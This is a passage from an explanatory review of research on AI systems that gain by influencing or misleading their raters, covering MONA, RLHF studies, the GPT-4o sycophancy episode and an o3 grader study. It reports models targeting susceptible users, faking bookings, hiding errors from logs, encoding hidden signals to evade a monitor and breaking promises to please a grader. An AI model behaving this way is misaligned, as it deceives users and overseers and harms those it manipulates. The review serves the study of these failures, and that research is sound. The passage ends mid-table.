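A learner that should ignore the future can still act as if it takes the future into account. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that can improve their results by changing the data they will face later. In the paper's terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if the training procedure would lead a learner to that behaviour. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

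One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. As in the flattery example, cooperating brings an immediate loss and a larger gain later. Cooperating here stands for unwanted influence, so an agent that is supposed to be short-sighted passes the test by defecting.

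Simple learners trained only on the current round's reward almost always passed. Many failed by cooperating when an outer loop called population-based training was added. This method trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and slightly changes every learner's learning rate. Larger populations and more frequent selection both made failure more common.

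A learner that happened to cooperate a lot made its own next rounds easier, so it scored well when the outer loop compared results, and the loop copied it. This happened without any individual learner becoming far-sighted.

Selection revealed the incentive even when it happened after every round, so the outer loop's longer time horizon can't explain the result. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop also picked up a correlation. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated last round too, and is probably benefiting from that. They tested this with a Q-learner that had no outer loop and valued only immediate reward. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

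The same confusion could affect a reward model. Suppose a flattering answer is rated 0.6 on its own and a plain one 0.8, but flattery adds 0.3 to the rating of the next answer. One group of raters has used a flattering policy for weeks, and another has used a plain one. After the first answer, the flattering policy receives 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 per answer, and the plain one receives 0.8. A reward model fitted to both sets of ratings would score flattering answers higher, although any single rater would score the plain answer higher whether or not they had just been flattered. The indirect effect enters the model's scores through the data, even though the model is frozen and has no term for h.

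### Swapping environments and rotating raters

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment. With ten learners and ten copies, each learner acts once in one copy and then moves to the next. A learner that cooperates improves the next round for whichever learner arrives after it, and gets no advantage over its rivals. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners with no outer loop, although with ten learners and selection after every round the behaviour still occurred up to 20% of the time.

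Rotating raters between models works the same way. If the raters in the example see the two policies' answers in random order, half of all answers follow a flattering one, so each policy gains 0.15 on average.

| Arrangement | Flattering policy | Plain policy |
|---|---|---|
| Each policy has its own raters | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Both policies share the raters | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The plain policy now leads by 0.2, which equals the direct effect. Rotation can't isolate that effect if every model in the pool flatters, because there is no plain policy for comparison.

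Context swapping did not work well in a more complicated test, a simulated news site. Showing users an article always made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed users' interests faster and further than ordinary training. Only fairly accurate recommenders showed this extra shift. Below about 60% accuracy, recommenders changed users less with population-based training than without it, which suggests that a learner has to be good at its task before it can benefit from changing people.

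The simulation was built so that the site would change its users, so it isn't evidence that real recommenders change theirs. But its result is a reason not to assume that rotating raters will work outside simple cases. A company also can't rotate its ordinary users, who mostly stay with the assistant they chose.

### Retraining on ratings that have already shifted

Iterated RLHF lets the policy affect its future training data, because each new reward model learns from ratings of the latest policy's answers. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how well these new ratings correct a reward model's inflated scores for unfamiliar answers.

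Over four rounds, the reward models' scores moved closer to the rater's true preferences, though the gains shrank after the third round and some overrating remained. Fitting each reward model to the ratings from all rounds so far worked best, as did restarting the policy from its original version each round.

The rater in these experiments was a large, fixed reward model. It rated each pair the same way in every round, so the results show how well the cycle corrects errors when the rater can't change. When the raters are people, earlier policies may have influenced them, and any shift they share enters the next reward model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect the effects of strain to enter it in the same way.

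Even so, the standard update does not reward the policy for causing the shift. The reward model stays fixed while developers train the policy, and the gradient (the calculation of which way to adjust the policy) treats the scores as given. Because no gradient passes through the rater, the update does not account for how the policy's current answers will change the raters and hence the next reward model.

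Ratings and outputs can still change each other over successive rounds of training. Suppose raters initially want a warmth of 1, and each new policy is exactly as warm as they currently like. Seeing a policy changes their taste to 1 plus half of its warmth. The first policy has a warmth of 1, the next 1.5, then 1.75, and the sequence levels off at 2. The raters end up wanting twice the warmth they began with, although no policy exploits how they learn, since each only matches their current taste. If raters instead added all of the policy's warmth to their starting taste, the sequence would run 1, 2, 3, 4 and never level off. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a loop of this kind, in which a model's outputs change what users prefer and those preferences determine which outputs are used in the next round of training.

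Keeping all the old ratings should slow such a loop, because after four rounds of equal size, the newest ratings make up only a quarter of the data. Whether that helps depends on why the raters changed. If they have been learning the guidelines, their old ratings are worse than their new ones.

### Where later ratings can get back in

Developers also choose between finished models, and this choice can work like Krueger and colleagues' outer loop. Suppose a company gives two versions of an assistant to separate groups of users for a month, then builds the next version from the one that gets more thumbs up. A version that made its users easier to please would have an advantage, even if its training rewarded each answer only for that answer's score.

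This pressure is probably much weaker than the pressure from training, because a company compares only a handful of versions while training adjusts a policy thousands of times. The versions may also hardly differ in how they affect people. The pressure disappears if the same rater compares the two versions' answers side by side and the rater changes only in how lenient they are.

Training on a long-term measure is a more powerful route. YouTube's recommender in 2016 chose each video separately, but it picked the one it predicted would lead to the most viewing time over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company repeatedly deploys such a system, records what happens and refits the predictions, the system approaches the policy a far-sighted learner would find.

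In the flattery example, a company could record the total rating of each conversation next to its opening answer. A model fitted to these records would predict 1.5 for the plain opening and 1.6 for the flattering one. A policy trained to give the highest-scoring answer, one answer at a time, would flatter. Repeating the recording, fitting and training would extend this to longer sequences, because each round's records would include the effects of what the previous policy had learned to do later in the conversation.

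The proof assumes accurate predictions and a world that otherwise stays the same, and neither assumption holds for real products. But it shows that a developer can't tell whether training is short-sighted just from the number of answers it scores at a time. If the score for one answer predicts whether the user will renew a subscription, it can already reflect weeks of consequences.

### Approval in place of later ratings

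Developers could avoid the incentive by refusing to credit any answer for what happens after it, but the policy would then never learn to ask a useful question first. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some of the benefit. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Each action earns

reward = immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Training maximises this reward for the current action only. The overseer has to judge the action before learning how things turned out.

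An ordinary learner has an incentive to control everything that affects its later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only what affects its current reward and approval. In the flattery example, an overseer who reads the first answer can approve of a good question because it will probably lead to a better second answer. The overseer has no reason to approve of flattery, and training does not credit the first answer with the extra 0.3 on the second.

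Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two tasks with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned points when the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of thorough tests.

In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, changing the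 nationality did not affect the decisions.

In the loan task, as in rater influence, an early output gained its value by changing how a later judge would decide. But the judge was the model itself, and none of the experiments had a human rater whose state could change.

The protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. When the researchers based approval on what a frozen copy of the model actually decided after reading the rewritten application, the hidden signals came back. Something similar could happen with raters if approval were based on a prediction market forecasting a user's later ratings. The flattering opening would be approved because the market would correctly forecast that flattery raises those ratings.

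MONA also doesn't change the direct effect. A policy can still flatter the overseer who is judging the current answer, and Farquhar and colleagues say the method doesn't fix this kind of sycophancy. It also doesn't stop a model from influencing people for reasons it picked up elsewhere, since it only removes the reward for doing so.

The method's main drawback is that the policy can't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to foresee. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues thought this drawback was too serious to justify using the method on the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour developers could usually notice and correct. They intended it for more capable systems.

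It is also unclear how well the method works when the overseer is imperfect. The third task in the original paper is a simple grid game in which an agent should push one box into a hole, but can block a camera and be rewarded for pushing in two. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the original results for a neural-network agent as a baseline and replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn what to approve of.

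| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned overseer (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent trained with the learned overseer did not use the trick, but this means little so far because the agent rarely did anything useful. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so its low score may reflect too little training rather than a flaw in the overseer. A longer run would show whether the agent learns the task, the trick or both.

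## Language models trained on users' approval

A chatbot trained on its users' approval could get better ratings by treating some users differently from others, or by changing users so that they rate it more highly later. Researchers have clearly shown that language models can learn to treat users differently, but there is much less evidence that any model has learned to change users to get better ratings later.

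### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. The same experiment on real people would have been expensive and, given what the chatbots learned, hard to justify.

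| Environment | What the user brings | Chatbot replies | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A harmful habit, such as gambling | 1 | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | A request for a flight or ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Up to 2 | To pretend the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Doubts about whether to try something risky | Up to 2 | To make the user more likely to try it |
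| Politics | A question that reveals the user's views | 1 | To agree, even with extreme views |

In each round, the chatbot talked to a batch of users, and a language model rated each reply from 1 to 10 as the user would. The researchers gave every reply in a conversation the average of that conversation's ratings, so an opening reply could get credit for a later rating. They treated the best sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs down. Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, then made the replies in the good conversations more likely and those in the bad ones less likely. The updated chatbot talked to new users in the next round.

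Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, and larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family learned it too. One chatbot told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that taking medication from work and selling it was a clever plan, and explained how to do it unnoticed.

A model produced the ratings by following instructions that the researchers had written. In the overspending version of the therapy environment, for example, the researchers told the rating model that the user wanted the chatbot to approve of the overspending. The experiment therefore tests whether a chatbot will learn to earn high ratings this way despite its safety training, but it doesn't show how many real people would give such ratings.

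### Singling out the susceptible

Williams and colleagues then changed most of the therapy users so that they gave high ratings to advice against the habit. Notes at the start of each conversation described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful habits in them and to behave well with everyone else.

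To see why training would lead to this strategy, suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and careful advice 3, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and careful advice 8.

| Chatbot's strategy | Average rating with 2% susceptible |
|---|---|
| Advise everyone carefully | 7.90 |
| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
| Encourage only the susceptible | 8.02 |

Because so few users are susceptible, encouragement raises the average rating only if the chatbot can identify them. With these ratings, encouraging a user raises the expected rating only if the chance that they are susceptible is above 50%.

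The clue can be unrelated to gullibility. In another version, with equal numbers of each kind of user, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage people who liked red. In a third version, both kinds of user began with the same notes and message, so the chatbot had to identify them from the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

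Paid annotators are usually anonymous to the model, which makes them harder to target. Williams and colleagues note an exception for annotators who chat with the model themselves, because they reveal things about themselves in the conversation.

### Whether the simulated users could change

The therapy experiments show that a model can find susceptible people, but not whether it can make people susceptible. In the 2% experiment, the conversation ended after one reply, so there was no later rating to influence. When users had identical openings, an early reply could help the chatbot identify the kind of user, but it couldn't change one kind into the other because the rating instructions for each were fixed. No user returned for a second conversation.

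In the advice environment, the chatbot comes closer to exploiting rater learning. Suppose a user wonders whether to try online bingo to unwind after work. The chatbot's first reply affects whether the user tries it. If they do, the simulation tells them that they enjoyed it, and the rating model has instructions to rate replies by how the user feels. Encouragement in the first reply can therefore raise the rating of the second, and training credits both replies with the average rating.

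Technically, this chatbot could gain from a change it had caused in its rater. But the researchers built the link between risky behaviour and good moods into the simulation, and describe it as unrealistic. The user's good mood also comes from the bingo, not from anything they have learned about the chatbot. It is unclear how much the link mattered, because users may have rated an encouraging first reply highly anyway. Training another chatbot on the first rating alone could test this. If it encouraged users just as often, the later rating would have added nothing.

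Williams and colleagues call what they found "feedback gaming" rather than "feedback tampering", an older term they think fits deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to a person's values. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, which would have allowed more time for slow influence. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour increased little beyond the level seen with one or two replies. This result is better evidence about the training method than about the safety of long conversations.

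### Safeguards that helped and backfired

Adding ordinary safety data to the training data did little to reduce harm in the therapy environment, even when it made up three-quarters of the total. The added data did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, which made the chatbot look safer than it was.

Filtering worked better, though not in all cases. Before each round of training, GPT-4o-mini removed the conversations it classified as harmful. The researchers tried four versions of the filter, including one that used the removed conversations as examples of what to avoid, and none was best in every environment. In the therapy and politics environments, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

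In the booking environment, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to discourage users from making the bookings they wanted instead. When a search for flights to Bali failed, one chatbot trained with a filter planned to bring up the user's worry about monkeys and suggest other dates or destinations. Such discouragement is harder to catch than a false confirmation, which the traveller would discover at the airport.

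Asking the chatbot to reason in writing before it replied didn't help either. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) mostly failed to detect the problem. The chatbot trained on a user population in which 2% were susceptible scored about the same as the original model, probably because the test prompts lacked the clues that triggered its bad behaviour. A policy that behaved badly only with people it had already won over would be even harder to detect, since a test would have to recreate each person's history with it.

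### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Friday, 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their feedback probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't report the effect of removing the thumbs data alone, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy that data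 caused.

OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

It later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to offer some versions to volunteers first.

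The episode is good evidence that a model can learn from users' approval how to please them, but not that it learned how users change. An agreeable reply can please someone who has never used the model before, so a fixed bias is enough to explain what happened. OpenAI's description of its training doesn't mention crediting a response for the same user's later ratings.

There is also no sign that the update made its users easier to please. User feedback was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it decided to withdraw the model. However, OpenAI hasn't published individual users' ratings over time, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

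OpenAI admitted in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. This should discourage flattery if people get tired of it, but like other long-term measures, it could also reward a policy for changing its users.

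### Hearts and "bye" at Meta

Meta has published more detailed results from training on live users' reactions. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users of its chatbot to one of three versions and recorded at least a million prompts for each. The version trained with the most weight on heart reactions received 28% more hearts than the version trained without them.

The share of replies containing "bye" also rose, from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart.

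Han and colleagues suggest using trust and retention (whether people keep using the chatbot) as future training signals. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active in their second week, but the researchers warn that retention can be much harder to predict from individual replies. That difficulty gives some protection for now, because a reward model can't train a policy to write replies that bring people back if it can't predict which replies will do so.

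### How people change with repeated use

Several experiments have found that agreeable assistants change people, but not all of the changes would raise the assistant's later ratings.

Some effects appear after very little contact. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that agreeable answers made people surer they were right in a personal conflict, by about two points on the rating scale, and less willing to repair the relationship. When the AI wrote in a less human-like style, agreeable answers also raised people's trust in it by about half a point. In a more human-like style, they barely affected trust but still made people just as sure of themselves.

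In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied longer use through a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Most discussed personal problems with GPT-4o in 12 sessions, and the rest used no AI. The researchers randomly assigned each GPT-4o user to a version that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them.

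People felt more understood by the agreeable version than by the neutral one, and the difference grew slightly over the three weeks. No other session rating rose, and mood and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly.

The agreeable version also weakened people's usual preference for asking friends and family for advice, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral group. People who used the agreeable version were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people as before. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an assistant that always seems to understand may raise the standard by which people judge each other. If people also judged rival assistants by that standard, the agreeable one could gain an advantage without its own ratings rising.

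*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that the appeal of a friendly AI can fade. In the four-week trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 70B every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have feelings and took a personal interest in the user. This style differs from agreeing with people, but people tend to like both at first.

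After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the lead was only 4 points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the colder ones more so. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed.

People grew more attached to the AI even as it appealed to them less. Each week they felt sadder when their conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. These versions also made people more interested in future AI companionship. About 23% of all participants became more attached to their AI while liking it less.

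These trials suggest that how much a policy gains from befriending its users depends heavily on the training signal. A policy trained on ratings would gain little, because users' ratings of friendly versions fell over time, but one trained to bring people back might gain more, because people grew more attached even as they enjoyed the conversations less.

Neither trial trained a policy on people's responses, and neither directly measured whether people's standards had changed, because each group rated different conversations. A future trial could end by asking every group to rate the same set of replies. If people who had used an agreeable assistant rated agreeable replies higher than the other groups did, that would suggest the assistant had changed their standards in a way a policy could exploit.

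### What memory adds

So far, memory seems more useful for recognising users than for changing them, although the evidence is limited. In the therapy experiments, the notes that showed which users were susceptible were labelled as the AI's memory. In the British trial, people noticed when the AI remembered earlier conversations, but Kirk and colleagues found that memory made little difference to most outcomes. The assistants in the American trial remembered nothing between sessions, yet their users felt increasingly understood. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

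### What Claude's users approve of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an AI classifier to examine more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, moral judgements that weren't their own, or plans that didn't fit their values. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

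Approval stayed above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted on the AI's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, often because they said they regretted doing so. Approval therefore seems to be a poor warning of harm that users haven't noticed. But the comparison can't show that users preferred the risky replies, because they never saw alternative replies from Claude.

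The share of potentially harmful conversations grew over the year. Users may have come to trust Claude more, and Claude may have learned to exploit that trust. More simply, people may have become more comfortable discussing personal problems, or different people may have started giving feedback. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart, partly because they didn't follow individual users across conversations.

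They also tested whether a standard Anthropic reward model would favour such replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such replies, generated 32 replies to each and selected the one the reward model scored highest. The selected replies were about as likely to be harmful in this way as replies chosen at random, so the reward model neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged them. It scored one reply at a time, so the test can't show whether a reply that made a user more trusting would lead to better ratings for Claude later.

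## Answers that mislead raters whose standards stay the same

A rater who has never seen a model's output before can still accept a wrong answer if it comes with a persuasive argument. Most of the evidence that RLHF misleads people is of this kind, and it is easy to mistake for evidence that policies exploit how people learn.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two tasks and then asked people to judge the results. In one task, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs to solve competition problems. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could compare people's judgments with the correct ones.

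For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the researchers rewarded passing the problem's two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests.

After training, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. Nobody told them whether an output came from the policy before or after RLHF.

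| Task | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' accuracy hardly improved, but the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points, and the rate for wrong programs rose by 18.3 points. Both are relative increases of about 60%. The paper's abstract gives the point figures as percentages.

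After RLHF, the policy invented more believable evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which faulty programs often passed. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The program the policy wrote before RLHF passed 58% of the full set, and its error was easy to spot.

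The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the later programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a policy for being correct instead, its accuracy improved and people's acceptance of its wrong outputs rose much less.

None of this requires the raters to learn. Training scored each output separately against a fixed reward, and the evaluators started only after training had ended, so the policy had no chance to learn how to make them more lenient. The evaluators may have changed as they worked through their items, but they judged outputs from both versions, so if they became less careful in general, that should have affected both.

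### A dispute about the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of the question-answering experiment and found serious problems with its training. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

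The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument. Without the passage, it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it. In the rerun, the policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then switched to a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose.

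Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check a long source either. Their paper doesn't mention the omission and describes the training as standard practice, although a company that wanted correct answers would normally let its model read the passage.

The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but not the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular policies. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the corrected policy's remaining wrong answers, 28% of the total, were also more convincing than before.

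The critics reran only the version with the general reward model. The flaw was milder in the programming task, where the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. The critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. One of them, Micah Carroll, helped run the experiments in which chatbots learned to target susceptible simulated users.

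### Raters who see only part of what happened

A rater may be unable to judge an output correctly, even with unlimited time, because they can't see all of the policy's work. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what RLHF teaches a policy in this situation.

In their main example, an assistant installs software and the rater reads the log. The assistant can add a short command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the installation then fails, the failure doesn't appear in the log, and the rater has to guess whether the assistant hid an error or never tried.

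Suppose, with invented numbers, that a failure with a visible error is worth 0 to the rater, skipping the installation is worth 3, and a failure with a hidden error is worth −1 because it will be harder to fix. If the rater thinks there is a probability p that the assistant hid an error, a silent log looks worth

3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p.

The silent log looks better than a visible error whenever p is below 0.75. At p = 0.25, it looks worth 2, although the hidden failure is actually worth −1. Skipping the installation would leave the same silent log, but an attempt might succeed, so the policy learns to attempt the installation and hide any errors.

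The general result follows from a simple identity:

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate.

RLHF favours the policy with the highest average apparent value. Suppose this policy is truly worse than the best one but looks better to the rater. Then the rater must overestimate it more than the best policy, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, because the policy gives up real value to make its work more visible. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no message and the rater suspects the policy skipped it, the policy may learn to print a long log that the rater would prefer not to read.

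The proof assumes unlimited ratings and a rater who chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, based on how good each outcome seems. It predicts which kinds of failure can occur, but not how often they will in real products.

One possible remedy is for the training algorithm to account for what the rater believes when part of the work is hidden. In small simulations, this produced the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed, although the researchers attribute one of the three to luck. The method requires knowing the rater's beliefs precisely, and even that can be insufficient. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so the rater's choices can't show which kind of assistant they would prefer.

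Lang and colleagues explicitly assume a "stateless" rater, so p is the same for the hundredth log as for the first. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) instead models the rater as having a hidden internal state that affects their feedback.

The installation example can also involve rater learning if p can change. A sceptical rater with p = 0.9 values a silent log at −0.6, so hiding errors doesn't benefit the policy. If a run of honest logs lowers p to 0.5, the rater values a silent log at 1, and hiding errors does benefit the policy. This rater now resembles the one who stopped checking references.

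Learning can also protect a rater. Lang and colleagues show that if a rater knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly about it, the policy's average apparent value would equal its average true value. A rater who discovers a few hidden errors gets closer to knowing how the policy behaves, so hiding errors becomes less effective.

### Ratings after the consequences

Another way to deal with misleading answers is to have people rate them after finding out how things went. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper who rates the advice at the end of the chat has to guess whether the product will suit them, and the chatbot can influence that guess.

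The researchers trained one set of chatbots on ratings given straight after the chat, and another on ratings given after the purchase and its outcome. A language model played the shopper, gave the ratings and simulated the outcomes. In principle, the chatbot can't improve the outcome just by making claims about a product, because the simulator can determine whether a television, for example, has the right resolution without reading the chatbot's claims.

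When chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, simulated shoppers became more satisfied as training went on, but their purchases got worse. One of these chatbots told a shopper who needed an 8K television that two of the three options had 8K resolution, when none did. The chatbot trained on delayed ratings told the truth.

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Utility was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the shopper's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

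| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned the outcome. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well they had done.

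This large improvement came from changing only when the rating was given. But the task suits the method unusually well, because each product either meets the requirement or doesn't, and the shopper finds out at once. People might take years to discover that medical or career advice was bad.

Delayed ratings correct false predictions but not changes in taste. In the conspiracy theory example, Bob would still be pleased a month later if he had been converted. Like other long-term measures, delayed ratings from real users could also reward a policy for changing those users. MONA avoids this incentive by keeping real outcomes out of the reward. A developer worried about both problems therefore has to choose carefully which consequences count. Whether a television has 8K resolution is a fairly safe choice, because the chatbot can't affect it.

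### Siding with the grader

Training strengthens whatever behavior scores well, so a policy can learn to mislead people without representing who grades it or what they want. But some models seem to act on beliefs about their grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training.

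They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The first copy should be more honest if the model tries to do what its developers want, and the second should be if it tries to score well with the grader.

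In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, then complete a coding task that was hard without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any documents, so it may already have been acting as if the grader wanted the task completed. The gap also widened in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report.

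The researchers also taught the models conflicting preferences about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader on average, while their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear in some tests and uncertain in others. All the evidence on o3 comes from a single training run.

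A policy that acts on its beliefs about the grader is closer to exploiting a grader who changes. The policies that Wen and colleagues trained would need new training to adapt to a change in raters' standards. But the late version of o3 changed its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, although nobody had rewarded it for the new behaviour. If such a model believed that a grader stops checking after several good answers, it might act on that belief too.

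To exploit how a grader learns, a model would also have to predict how its own answers affect the grader, and give up something now for a better grade later. Højmark and colleagues tested neither ability. They supplied the model's beliefs, described a grader with fixed preferences, and mostly used short tasks. Their method could be adapted by having one copy of a model read that its grader becomes more trusting after careful work, and another read that the grader judges every answer afresh. If only the first copy did careful early work and then cut corners, that would suggest it was planning around how the grader would change.

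### Comparing fresh and experienced raters

Rising ratings aren't enough to confirm that a policy is exploiting how raters learn, and neither is a trend in the preference data. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed that a model's own outputs can skew that data even when raters' standards stay the same.

A better test extends the one for finding the cause of rater drift, which compares raters used to different policies. The developer could add a group of raters new to the job and give all the raters the same wrong answers. The percentages below are invented to show the patterns to look for.

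| What is happening | New raters accept | Raters used to another policy accept | Raters used to this policy accept |
|---|---|---|---|
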